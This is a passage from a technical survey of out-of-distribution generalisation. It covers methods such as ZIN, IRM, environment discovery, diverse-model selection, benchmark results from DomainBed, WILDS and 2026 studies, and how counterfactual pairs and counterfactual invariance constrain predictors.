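EIIL's training accuracy was nearly the same in the two versions, 72.5% and 74.0%, as one would expect if it learned to use shape in both. Its success on the usual Colored MNIST therefore shows only that its assumption, that the feature an ERM model prefers is the spurious one, is correct for that dataset, not that it can discover which feature is stable. The assumption may often be reasonable, since networks tend to learn simple features and backgrounds are often simpler than objects, but the training data can't confirm it.

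### Information that breaks the tie

Complete environment labels are not the only way to distinguish the two versions. Lin and colleagues suggest using an additional variable Z, such as the time or place at which somebody recorded each example. Their method, ZIN, learns a function ρ that assigns examples to environments using Z alone. It looks for the assignment that makes the current predictor appear least stable, while training the predictor to be stable under it:

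minimise over Φ and w, maximise over ρ and all w_k:  
R(w, Φ) + λ · Σ_k [R_k(w, Φ) − R_k(w_k, Φ)]

R is the average error, R_k is the error in inferred environment k, w is the shared classifier and w_k is a classifier trained for environment k alone. The bracketed term measures how much the error in environment k would fall if w_k replaced w. If Φ contains only stable features, this reduction should be zero.

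For this to work, Z has to meet two conditions. They use the conditional entropy H, which is the lowest cross-entropy loss that any predictor can reach with the given information:

H(Y | stable features, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | stable features) for every ρ  
H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) < H(Y | X_s) for every spurious feature X_s and at least one ρ

The first condition means that, once the stable features are known, Z gives no further information about the label. It rules out any Z that is a direct effect of the label or a direct cause missing from the stable features. The second requires Z to reveal a change in every spurious feature. Lin and colleagues prove that, with some further assumptions, ZIN selects exactly the stable features when both conditions hold and the wrong ones when either fails.

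One of the further assumptions is that a spurious feature is still penalised when it is combined with other features. The split on X1 in the running regression breaks this assumption, because the relation between X2 and Y differs between the two halves but the relation between Y and both inputs together stays the same.

In one simulation, the stable feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, while the spurious feature agreed with it 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. With the time of each example as Z, ZIN reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst of four test environments, close to the 85.5% of IRM, which was given the true split into halves. ERM reached 57.3%, EIIL 16.8% and HRM 50.0%, which is no better than guessing.

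Choosing Z is harder with real data. Lin and colleagues trained a network to recognise smiles in CelebA photographs, with gender as the spurious feature. They gave ZIN other annotations, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses. ZIN's worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, the same as ERM's, and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which was given the gender labels, reached 75.0%. One of the seven annotations was high cheekbones, which may well break the first condition because smiling raises the cheeks.

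Another test was to classify land cover in Africa after training on satellite data from other continents. ZIN's accuracy was 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate, compared with 64.8% for EIIL and 58.3% for ERM. Lin and colleagues say accuracy was lower with climate because climate helps predict land cover directly, which violates the first condition.

### Using partitions already in the data

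A researcher can also choose the partition directly. *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization* (Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2020) did this for visual question answering, where a network answers questions about images. Such networks often guess from the wording of the question. In the VQA-CP dataset, the most common answer to questions beginning "What sport" is "tennis" in the training data but "skiing" in the test data.

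The method trains one feature extractor for all environments and a separate final classifier for each. It penalises differences between the classifiers' weights during training and uses the average of these weights at test time. The table gives the accuracy on questions whose answer is something other than a number, yes or no.

| How the researchers formed the environments | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
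| No split (ordinary training) | 43.3% |
| At random | 43.5% |
| By clustering questions with similar words | 46.4% |
| By 65 labelled question types | 47.6% |

Splitting the data at random gave almost no improvement, as expected. Splitting by question type worked best, but VQA-CP is designed so that the relation between question types and answers differs between training and test. This split therefore used knowledge of which correlation would change.

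The question type is also part of the input. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best predictor from the whole question and image would be the same in every environment, so the penalty couldn't rule it out. The gain must therefore depend on the limits of the network and the data.

Teney and colleagues also treated two existing datasets of questions about images as separate environments. Compared with pooling the datasets, this raised accuracy on the validation set of one of them only from 63.3% to 63.8%. In a third experiment, each environment contained a different wording of the same questions. This helped when training data were scarce, but the benefit disappeared with the full dataset, probably because it already covered the different wordings well enough.

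### Creating the environments

*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) creates environments by transforming the training data. The researcher specifies a family of transformations, such as rotating the images or changing how often colour agrees with the label. The method learns how often to use each transformation while it trains the predictor, and can apply the penalty from IRM, V-REx or CORAL across the resulting environments. A further penalty keeps the learned frequencies close to a chosen starting distribution.

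With the IRM penalty, this method raised worst-case accuracy on rotated digits from 65.8% to 94.2%. But ordinary IRM had trained only on digits turned by 0 and 90 degrees, and the test also included 45, 135 and 180 degrees. The adaptive version learned to use all the rotations about equally, so it had already trained on the test angles.

On Colored MNIST, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 72.3%. The method settled on environments in which colour agreed with the label about 65% of the time on average, which is less often than shape does. ERM should prefer shape on such data too, so the improvement may come partly from a weaker colour correlation and not from a better comparison between environments. (The experiments of Zheng and Teng had the same problem.)

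Matymov and colleagues acknowledge that the researcher must still specify the transformations. A researcher who includes changes of colour but not of shape has already supplied the information that Lin and colleagues showed was missing from the pooled data.

### Training different models and choosing later

*Evading the Simplicity Bias*, by Teney and colleagues, trains models to differ from one another and then chooses among them, so it doesn't have to determine which feature is stable until after training. If it chooses with a small validation set, only that set has to come from the new conditions, and the training examples need no environment labels.

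Different random starts are not enough to make the models differ, since they all tend to find the same simple feature. The method therefore adds a penalty on the similarity of the models' input gradients, which show how each prediction responds to small changes in the input:

minimise Σ_i R(f_i) + λ · Σ_{i≠j} Σ_k ∇f_i(x_k) · ∇f_j(x_k)

Here f_i is the i-th model and x_k is the k-th training example. In practice, the models share a feature extractor, and x_k is its output. Two models may make the same predictions on the training data, but if their gradients differ, their predictions diverge as the inputs move away from that data.

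For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights. The rules "predict X1" and "predict X2" have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their product is zero and there is no penalty. But in the running regression example with s = 10, the first rule has a training error of 10, compared with about 1 for the second. The method would find the first rule only if the diversity penalty outweighed this difference. It is better suited to data in which several features predict the label about equally well.

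The image collages described earlier are an example of such data, because all four of their blocks predict the label. The table gives the accuracy of the best model for each block on data where only that block was informative. The last column gives the accuracy of the same architecture when it was trained with only that block informative.

| Informative block | Best of 32 ordinary models | Best of 96 diverse models | Trained on that block alone |
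|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| Colour photograph | 50.1% | 61.7% | 68.7% |
| Average | 62.7% | 78.5% | 83.9% |

The improvement was much smaller on PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Teney and colleagues trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth. Averaged over the four choices of test style, the best of 64 independently trained models had an accuracy of 82.9%, and the best of 64 diverse models had 84.2%. A randomly chosen diverse model also had 82.9%.

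For these figures, the researchers picked the best model by its accuracy on the test data, which they argue measures what a perfect selection method could achieve. To check that the chosen model was not just lucky, they took the one that did best on art paintings and tested it on detecting horses and people in a different image collection. Its AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the best independently trained model, so at least some of its advantage carried over.

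A small validation set would be enough to choose between models only if their accuracies differed widely. With 100 labelled collages from the new conditions, one could easily tell a model with 85% accuracy from one that guesses. On PACS, however, the best diverse model was only 1.3 percentage points better than a random one, while the standard error of an accuracy near 85% is about 3.6 points with 100 images. Reducing that error to one point takes about 1,300 images.

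## How much multi-environment training methods have gained in benchmarks

Papers that introduce a method for OOD generalisation nearly always report that it beats ERM. In benchmarks that compare many methods under the same conditions, the gains over ERM have usually been small or absent. ERM also trains on several environments in these benchmarks, so the results measure how much the training method adds, not how much varied data helps.

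### DomainBed and the choice of model

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark that changed how researchers saw progress in the field. Earlier papers had used different networks, tuning and model-selection rules, which made their results hard to compare. DomainBed has seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST, PACS with its four visual styles, and wildlife photographs from cameras at different locations. Each domain in a dataset is used in turn for testing, while models train on the others.

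Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared 14 algorithms, using the same network for all of them on a given dataset and giving each the same tuning budget of 20 random hyperparameter settings per test domain. They repeated the whole search three times. When they chose settings using held-out images from the training domains, ERM had an average accuracy of 66.6% over the seven datasets and IRM had 65.4%. CORAL had the highest average, 67.5%, which was only 0.9 percentage points above ERM.

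They also tried choosing the settings with images from the test domain. The table shows the effect on Colored MNIST, averaged over its three possible test environments.

| Images used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| From the training domains | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| From the test domain | 57.8% | 67.7% |

Somebody has to pick the strength of IRM's penalty. Held-out images from the training environments favour a weak penalty, because colour predicts their labels well. Images from an environment where the colours are reversed favour a strong one. Almost all of IRM's ten-point lead in the second row therefore depends on information that nobody has before the new conditions arrive. Some earlier papers had chosen their settings with test data or had not said how they chose them, so their reported gains could include the same advantage. (The original Colored MNIST experiment had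 this problem too.)

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) built *WILDS* from shifts that arise in practice, such as those between hospitals, regions and laboratory batches. In Camelyon17, one of its ten datasets, the task is to detect tumour tissue in microscope images. ERM's accuracy was about 93% on new images from the training hospitals but 70% at another hospital. Group DRO reached 68% there, IRM 64% and CORAL 60%. These figures varied by several points between runs, so the ranking is uncertain, but all three methods stayed far below 93%.

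### Two large comparisons from 2026

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods. For each method, they tried the default settings and ten random alternatives, and chose between them using held-out data from the training domains. The accuracies are averages over three random starts.

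| Task | ERM | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) |
| Actions in different kitchens | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) |
| Faults in motors running at different speeds | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) |
| Sentiment in videos from different collections | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal. That is fair for the first row, where the difference of 2.0 points has a standard error of about 1.2 and MOOSA is the best of eight candidates. It is less fair for the kitchens and motors, where the gains are 5 and 8 points.

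It is harder to know in advance which method to use. MBCD was best on the kitchen videos but worst on the motors, where it fell below ERM. MOOSA beat ERM in all four rows, but when the researchers replaced the convolutional networks with transformers, MOOSA fell below ERM on both action datasets. With transformers, the best method led ERM by only 0.7 points on the kitchen videos and 1.5 on the other action dataset.

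Most of the eight methods try to balance or combine the types of input, so this benchmark provides little evidence about methods that compare environments. JAT comes closest to comparing environments, since it uses adversarial training to make the features uninformative about the domain. It beat ERM by 3.2 points on the kitchens and by 1 point or less on the other three tasks.

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) compares ERM with 12 other training objectives, including CORAL, V-REx, Fishr and group DRO, in 410,400 experiments with four network architectures. The networks recognise activities such as walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. One set of tests used a dataset collected by other researchers, and the other used data from a new position of the phone on the body.

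None of the 12 methods was significantly better than ERM overall in either set of tests, and several were significantly worse on new datasets. ERM++ had the best average result on new datasets, but its 0.8-point lead over ERM was not significant. ERM++ improves ordinary training with steps such as averaging the network's weights over time, and does not compare environments.

Poorly chosen settings could also hurt performance. Across all the settings tried, only 21% of V-REx runs on new datasets beat plain ERM, and the average V-REx run was 7 points worse. Small shifts probably don't explain the lack of gains here, because a simple classifier could tell two phone positions apart about 96% of the time. Neither of these benchmarks included IRM.

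Napoli and Borin found larger gains when they also varied the network's starting weights and its architecture. On new datasets, the best combination raised accuracy from 67.6% to 70.5%. This combination paired ERM++ with DDG, which adapts the network's filters to each input. On new phone positions, the best combination raised accuracy by 4.9 points to 52.5%. Both improvements were statistically significant.

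These figures are probably too high, because the researchers ranked 260 combinations by their accuracy on the test domains, so the best scores are partly due to luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, because all ten of the best combinations on new datasets included DDG, one of only four architectural options. The gains also varied widely between networks. The weakest of the four networks improved from 63.0% to 72.5% with its best combination, while the others gained 2 to 3 points.

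The study also measured how much test data can help in deciding when to stop training. For each run, Napoli and Borin compared the version of the network that scored best on the training domains with the version that scored best on the test domain. The table gives the average gain over plain ERM for the ten best combinations that changed the objective, the starting weights and the architecture.

| Data used to decide when to stop | New dataset | New phone position |
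|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 2.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Test domain | 4.3 points | 7.6 points |

Plain ERM would also improve if test-domain data were used to choose when to stop training, so the second row overstates the advantage of these combinations. But it shows that training often produces, at some point, a better model than the one selected using data from the training domains.

### A method that reports gains on DomainBed

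Researchers continue to report improvements from new methods. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) report higher accuracy than strong baselines on DomainBed's datasets. Their network contains several small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each expert contributes to a prediction. A penalty makes features similar only between domains that rely on the same expert, so the network can keep a feature that is stable in only some of the domains.

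They support this design with a theorem about requiring the features to have the same distribution given the label in every domain. Each new domain adds constraints, so the features that satisfy them can only lose information about the label. This is correct, but an invariance penalty is supposed to remove some information, and the theorem does not distinguish intended losses from harmful ones. In the running regression, dropping X2 loses a great deal of information about Y, but it is still the right choice if somebody may set X2 to one million.

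The condition itself can also favour the wrong feature. In the regression, the distribution of X2 given Y is the same at s = 10 and s = 20, while the variance of X1 given Y rises from 5 to 10. A penalty that compares features separately for each label would therefore keep X2 and reject X1. Experts would not solve this, because X2 meets the condition in both domains.

If two groups of hospitals give different diagnoses to identical scans, a router cannot use a scan to determine which group's rule a new hospital follows. Routing should work better when the inputs show which group a new domain resembles. Earlier gains shrank in DomainBed, so an independent comparison would be more informative than the reported improvement.

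### Do the benchmarks reward invariance?

ERM could also do well because using spurious features does not hurt its accuracy on the test domains, as Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* Invariance helps only if the spurious correlation becomes weak enough to mislead, so a change in the correlation is not sufficient. Suppose shape agrees with the label in 75% of both training and test images, while colour agrees in 85% of training images and 80% of test images. A rule based on colour still beats one based on shape by 5 points on the test images. The shape rule wins only if colour's agreement there falls below 75%.

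Salaudeen and colleagues propose checking a benchmark by comparing the accuracy of many trained models on the training and test distributions. If the models that are most accurate on the training distribution are also most accurate on the test distribution, giving up training accuracy to remove a spurious feature does not improve a model's benchmark score. They find this pattern in most of the popular benchmarks.

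Their argument explains why invariance would not help on many datasets, but not why IRM only matched ERM on Colored MNIST in DomainBed when the settings had to be chosen without test data. The correlation between colour and label reverses in that dataset, so invariance should help, but the benchmark can only show a benefit if the method finds the invariant predictor.

In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the choice of features rather than the training method. They collected 16 prediction tasks, each with several domains, from tabular data on health, employment, education and similar subjects. For each task, they used knowledge of the subject to pick the features that plausibly cause the outcome, then compared models that used only those features with models that used all of them.

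In all 16 tasks, models trained on all features were more accurate than models trained only on causal features, both in the training domain and in the new one. Using only causal features also did not reduce the drop in accuracy between domains. Methods designed to exploit causal structure did no better than ordinary models trained on the same causal features.

One likely reason is that a table rarely records every cause of an outcome, and other features can stand in for the missing ones. If X1 were missing from the running regression example, a model restricted to causes would have to predict zero, with an error of 20 at s = 10. A model that used X2 would have an error of 0.95. Ignoring X2 would then make sense only if a drastic change to it were a real possibility.

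The two papers largely agree that non-causal features keep working under the shifts people usually test. Salaudeen and colleagues consider this a flaw in the tests and want benchmarks in which spurious correlations mislead models. Nastl and Hardt's tasks use ordinary differences between populations, and their results suggest that spurious correlations may rarely reverse in this kind of data. The results are less informative about rare events or deliberate interference, where a single reversal could do a lot of damage.

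In real data, a useful input can become harmful. Dong and colleagues trained models to judge sentiment from the picture, sound and text of English videos, then tested them on Chinese ones. Removing the text at test time raised ERM's accuracy from 62.8% to 65.9% and did not lower accuracy for any of the nine methods. The training data came from one English collection, so comparing environments could not have shown that the text would become unreliable.

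### Averaging over differences between environments

All invariance methods assume that some features have the same relation to the label everywhere. If hospitals use different criteria for a diagnosis, this may be false for every feature. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, model such differences and then average over them. Their model predicts

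expected Y = g(β · f(x) + γ_e), with γ_e drawn from a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance σ²

Here f is a neural network shared by all environments, β is a list of weights and g converts the score into a prediction. The random intercept γ_e raises or lowers the score for every example from environment e, for instance to account for a hospital's low threshold for diagnosis. Training estimates σ² along with the network, using the fact that all examples from one hospital have the same γ_e.

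The value of γ_e is unknown for a new hospital, so the model averages its prediction over the possible values. Suppose a patient's score is 2, which a logistic function turns into a probability of 0.88. If σ is 2, averaging lowers the probability to 0.78. In two-class problems, averaging never changes which label is more likely. Any gain in accuracy therefore has to come from training, where the intercept can absorb differences between hospitals that f might otherwise fit.

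Slavutsky and Blei also work out when this should beat an invariant representation. They measure how much information about the label is lost when f(x) replaces x. Up to a term that is the same for every f, this loss equals

I(Y; E | f(X)) + I(Y; X | E, f(X))

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and E is the environment. The first term is what the environment still reveals about the label once the features are known. The second is what the features have left out of the input that would still help someone who knew the environment. An invariance method tries to make only the first term small. The random-intercept model should do better when its features reduce the second term by more than they increase the first.

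This can happen when the environment affects the label directly and the input contains clues about the environment, or when the input shows the true causes only imperfectly, as a scan shows a disease. If the causes can be fully recovered from the input and the label depends on nothing else, minimal representations of both kinds can be the same.

The calculation is about average loss over new environments from the same population as the training environments. In the running regression example, someone who expects only environments like the two in training should therefore use X2. Someone who shares IRM's goal of low error in the worst possible environment should leave it out.

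In a simulation where the environment shifted the label directly, the random-intercept model came close to the lowest possible loss, while ERM, IRM and V-REx did clearly worse. The model also had the highest accuracy on Camelyon17 and on four tasks of predicting whether a molecule is active in a laboratory test.

The molecule results may be less impressive than they look. On one task, the accuracy was 82.8% with no variation across repetitions, which is what a model that calls every molecule inactive would produce. If 82.8% of the molecules are inactive, predicting a 17.2% chance of activity for every molecule would give a Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) of 0.142, which is lower, and so better, than the random-intercept model's 0.149 and ERM's 0.192. The random-intercept model may therefore have beaten the other methods mainly because they were overconfident.

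### Combining stable features with the raw image

In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping unstable information even when stable features exist. Their task is segmentation, which means marking the organ or tumour in a three-dimensional scan. They give a segmentation network both the raw image and stable features from anatomix, a network that some of them had earlier trained on synthetic scans. During training, they randomly hide some of these inputs so that the segmentation network cannot rely on the image alone.

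They prove that if the raw image contains anything useful beyond the stable features, the best predictor for any given environment has a lower loss when it uses both the image and the stable features than when it uses the stable features alone. But the best predictor may differ between environments, as it does in the running regression, and training must produce a single predictor before the new environment is known. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a trained network will use the extra information safely.

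The experiments are more persuasive. The table gives Dice scores, which measure how much the predicted and true regions overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100. GIN+IPA, the strongest competitor overall, alters the appearance of the training images.

| Shift between training and test | ERM | GIN+IPA | Image and stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT to MRI, abdomen | 57.4 | 66.5 | 67.5 |
| New MRI sequence, brain tumours | 38.9 | 44.7 | 46.2 |
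| CT to MRI, blood vessels of the brain | 24.6 | 37.6 | 47.8 |
| Mild to severe heart disease | 63.6 | 64.7 | 65.8 |
| New imaging phase, abdomen | 25.3 | 50.3 | 46.0 |
| New site, prostate | 83.0 | 84.1 | 84.7 |

The standard errors range from about 0.5 to 3.4 points, so several of the smaller differences could be due to chance. On validation data, combining the image with the stable features beat the stable features alone on all six datasets, by 0.5 to 6 points at the best masking rate. This supports the paper's title for one set of stable features, though the image might add less to a richer set. Diaz and colleagues did not use environment labels, so they did not test whether training with IRM or a similar method would be enough.

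### How much the varied data contribute

Some experiments vary the number of training domains. When Dong and colleagues trained ERM on videos from one kitchen and tested it on videos from another, accuracy averaged 51.3%. Training on two kitchens raised the average to 59.8%. This gain of 8.5 points is larger than the 5.1 points by which the best specialised method beat ERM when both were trained on the same two kitchens.

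The difference was much larger for the motors. In the hardest case, all nine methods had an accuracy below 19% after training on one operating condition. After training on three, they reached between 71% and 84% on the same test condition. Dong and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent progress in training on several domains may come from this broader coverage.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of variety, because every added domain also brings more examples, and one of the added motor conditions may have been closer to the test condition. Nguyen and colleagues came closer by adding domains while keeping the training budget fixed. Accuracy rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to the growing number of invariance constraints, but each domain also received a smaller share of the budget. Their method held up better as the number of domains grew.

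Broader training data can help much more than specialised methods when the data cover the test conditions. Dong and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model already trained on a large collection of captioned images from the web. Without any training on the benchmark's domains, CLIP recognised 91.1% of the actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters, compared with 71.0% for the best specialised method, although its training images may have included similar scenes. On the kitchen videos, CLIP reached 33.0%, compared with 59.8% for ERM.

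## What a counterfactual pair tells a learner

Methods such as IRM compare averages over many examples to estimate which features have a stable relation to the label. A counterfactual pair provides some of this information with two examples. A label-preserving pair, such as the same cow on grass and on sand, shows which differences a predictor should ignore. A label-changing pair shows which differences the predictor should respond to. For example, replacing "gripping" with "tedious" may turn a positive film review into a negative one.

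### Edits and structural counterfactuals

In a structural equation model, "counterfactual" has a stricter meaning. To compute one, an analyst keeps an example's noise terms, changes one equation and recalculates everything downstream. Take an example from the running regression with X1 = 2, Y = 5 and X2 = 6, so that the noise is 3 in Y and 1 in X2. If X1 had been 4, Y would have been 7 and X2 would have been 8. An editor who changes X1 to 4, however, leaves X2 at 6. In the model, this edit is two interventions, one that sets X1 to 4 and one that holds X2 at 6.

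This affects what a learner can infer. Suppose a linear predictor v1·X1 + v2·X2 must reproduce the change in label within each pair.

| Change to the example | New X1 and X2 | New Y | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor changes X2 | 2 and 10 | 5 | v2 = 0 |
| An editor changes X1 | 4 and 6 | 7 | v1 = 1 |
| Structural counterfactual with X1 = 4 | 4 and 8 | 7 | v1 + v2 = 1 |
| Structural counterfactual with Y = 7 | 2 and 8 | 7 | v2 = 1 |

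ERM's weights at s = 10 are 0.09 and 0.91. They already add up to 1, as the structural counterfactual for X1 requires, so that pair can't correct them. The structural counterfactual for Y is worse, because it requires the predictor to rely on the spurious feature. The edits are more useful because they break the link between Y and X2.

The label-changing edit fixes v1, the weight on X1, at 1 but does not constrain v2, the weight on X2. Fitting v2 to the training data at s = 10 then gives 0.48. The label-preserving edit fixes v2 at 0, and fitting v1 to the same data then gives the correct weight of 1.

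### One pair removes one direction

For a linear predictor with weights w, equal outputs on the two inputs x and x′ mean that

w · (x − x′) = 0

If the inputs differ only in X2, by an amount c, the condition is v2·c = 0, so v2 must be zero however small c is. With d inputs, k pairs whose differences are linearly independent restrict w to d − k dimensions. For example, if 10 of 20 inputs are spurious, ten suitable pairs force the weights on those inputs to zero, and ERM can then fit the other ten weights. This also works if the inputs are scrambled, since the differences can point in any direction.

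The number of pairs is similar to the number of environments that Rosenfeld and colleagues found necessary in their linear model, one more than the number of spurious features. But each environment must contain enough examples to estimate a relation. In the earlier example with noise variances of 1 and 3, detecting the change in X2's weight took about 63 examples per environment. An exact pair needs no averaging because X1 and the noise in Y are the same in both examples. Pairs would also distinguish the two versions of Colored MNIST that Lin and colleagues used to show that pooled data are ambiguous. If the same digit appears in both colours with the same label, shape must be the stable feature.

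To make a counterfactual pair, somebody has to know what can change without changing the label. In *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) ask whether a coloured elephant is still an elephant. A person who wrongly decides that colour doesn't matter will remove a useful feature, and can't detect the mistake from the original training data. Someone who compares environments instead has to assume that a stable relation exists, but doesn't have to say which features it involves.

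A counterfactual pair also constrains a neural network less than the linear argument suggests. A linear predictor that is unaffected by one change in X2 is unaffected by all of them, but a network that gives the same output for a cow on grass and on sand may still give a different output for a cow on snow.

### Ways to train on pairs

The simplest approach is counterfactual augmentation, which adds the altered examples to the training set and then applies ERM. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes how this can break the association between the label and "style" features, those that may vary without changing the label. In the regression, suppose we copy every example and add independent noise of variance V to X2 in the copy. The average squared error over originals and copies is then

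original error + (V/2) · v2²

At s = 10, the weight on X2 falls from 0.91 to 0.16 with V = 100 and to 0.002 with V = 10,000. How much plain augmentation reduces the weight on the spurious feature therefore depends on the size and number of the edits.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses label-changing edits in a model where the label is +1 or −1 and influences both robust and spurious Gaussian features. Ordinary training can't distinguish the two kinds of feature because they play similar roles in generating the data. Suppose an editor copies every example, flips the copy's label, changes its robust features to match and leaves its spurious features unchanged. Each spurious value then occurs equally often with both labels, and if the features are independent given the label, least squares gives the spurious features no weight. The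 same happens to any robust feature the editor doesn't change.

Augmentation does little if the copies preserve the spurious correlation. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained a network to detect glasses in celebrity photographs, after lowering the quality of those with glasses. They added copies of 5,000 of these photographs, each with a quality drawn from the same low range. Low quality still predicted glasses, so the network still misclassified about 65% of test images when the correlation was reversed.

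Their alternative, a conditional variance penalty, uses the record of which copy belongs to which original. It groups examples that share a label and an identifier, such as the original image or the person shown, and minimises

average loss + λ · (1/m) · Σ_j (variance of the predictions in group j)

where m is the number of groups. An example without a partner forms its own group, with zero variance, so only some of the data need identifiers. For a pair, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the two outputs. With the same photographs and copies, this penalty lowered the error from about 65% to 13%.

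Ordinary weight decay makes all predictions more alike, but this penalty mainly reduces differences within groups, so the choice of group matters. In a gender classification experiment, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also tried grouping all examples with the same label, which did not help when the spurious correlation reversed. Such groups contain many different people, so the penalty also discourages the network from responding to real differences between them.

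The method has a proven guarantee for logistic regression when style features affect the image linearly. With unlimited data and an infinite λ, it reaches the lowest possible worst-case loss under arbitrarily large changes in style, while ordinary training has an infinite worst-case loss. The guarantee requires the number of examples minus the number of groups to be at least the number of style dimensions. This matches the count of pairs above, because ten photographs of one person provide up to nine independent differences.

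A second theorem covers small changes in style and a version of the penalty that uses the standard deviation of the loss. If ξ is the largest expected shift, measured on a squared scale relative to the variation within groups, the right penalty strength is approximately

λ = √ξ

The analyst has to guess how much conditions will change, as with γ in anchor regression. If a style feature never varies within a group, the model is not protected against changes in it.

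*Gradient supervision* is designed for label-changing pairs. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, start from the approximation

f(x′) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · (x′ − x)

which holds when the two inputs are close together. The labels differ, so the outputs should differ too. For a gradient of a given length, they differ most when the gradient points along x′ − x. The method therefore adds this term to the ordinary loss, with a weight λ:

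1 − cos(angle between ∇f(x) and x′ − x)

Here x′ is the example with the higher label. The term is 0 when the directions match and 2 when they are opposite. The inputs are features from a pretrained network, not raw pixels or words. Each training step takes two extra backward passes through the network.

An edit to X1 in the running regression gives the direction (1, 0). The loss term is 0.90 for ERM's weights and 0 for the rule "predict X1", so gradient supervision removes X2, whereas training the model to reproduce the change in the label did not. It does this by treating everything the editor left unchanged as irrelevant. If Y had a second cause that no pair changed, the loss would push that cause's weight towards zero as well. With an equal mix of edits to both causes, the best compromise would keep both and still leave out X2.

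A learner gets information from how the examples are paired, and shuffling them would discard it. When researchers applied gradient supervision to randomly paired film reviews instead of true pairs, accuracy fell to about chance.

Contrastive losses act on the representation. For an example a, a common form is

−log [ exp(sim(a, p)) / (exp(sim(a, p)) + Σ_n exp(sim(a, n))) ]

where sim measures the similarity of two representations, p is an example that should have a representation similar to a's, and each n is one that should not. A label-preserving partner can serve as p and a label-changing partner as n. The dissimilar examples are necessary because a network could otherwise give every input the same representation. If a person knows that two inputs show the same object, they can serve as a and p even without a label. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) likewise assumes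 that inputs showing the same object in different domains share their causal features, although the data may not contain every such match.

Counterfactual pairs can also help after training. Teney and colleagues' method produces several models that are deliberately different from one another, and they suggest counterfactual examples as one way to choose among them.

### Counterfactual invariance

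Sometimes an analyst knows what should not influence a prediction but can't produce the altered examples. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, study this case. Let Z be the irrelevant attribute, such as a film's genre when the task is to predict a star rating from a review. X(z) is the review that would have existed if the genre had been z and all else had stayed fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

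f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

Nobody observes both versions of the review, so an analyst can't confirm this directly from the data. But invariance implies a statistical independence that the analyst can test, and which independence depends on how the data were generated.

| Causal direction | Why Y and Z are associated | Condition that invariance implies |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | Common cause or selection | f(X) is independent of Z among examples with the same label |
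| The input causes the label | Common cause | f(X) is independent of Z overall |
| The input causes the label | Selection | f(X) is independent of Z among examples with the same label |

Star ratings illustrate the case where the label causes the input, because reviewers write the text to explain their rating. Suppose 80% of romantic comedies and 40% of horror films get positive ratings. An invariant predictor uses only the parts of the text that genre does not affect. Those parts still reflect the rating, so the predictor should predict positive ratings more often for romantic comedies. Among films with the same rating, its predictions should not depend on genre. Any predictor that gave both genres the same proportion of positive predictions would be wrong for at least 20% of films, assuming equal numbers of each genre.

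Helpfulness votes illustrate the opposite direction, because readers vote after reading the review. Suppose Z is now the review's sentiment, and that people who review books are more cheerful and people who buy books give more votes. The type of product is then a common cause of Z and the number of votes, Y. The parts of the text that sentiment does not affect, such as the topic in this model, are unrelated to sentiment across all reviews. But they are related to it among reviews with the same number of votes, since a cheerful review that gets few votes probably has some other weakness. The condition therefore has to hold across all reviews rather than within each vote count.

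Selection differs because it depends on the label. For example, a dataset might include a negative review only if it received many votes. The condition must then hold separately for each label, provided that Z adds no useful information through the text.

Veitch and colleagues turn each condition into a penalty on the distance between the distributions of predictions for different values of Z. Training requires a record of Z, but not counterfactual pairs or multiple environments. The penalty has to match the causal direction. In one test, they trained models to recognise clothing reviews, then replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. The product category influences the text, so the right penalty compares reviews with the same label. That penalty made predictions less sensitive to the adjectives, while the penalty that compares all reviews regardless of label made them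 more sensitive.

Even the right condition doesn't guarantee invariance. Suppose a predictor outputs +1 for half the examples and −1 for the other half, and changing Z reverses every output. The outputs have the same distribution for both values of Z, but a set of counterfactual pairs would show that each one changes.

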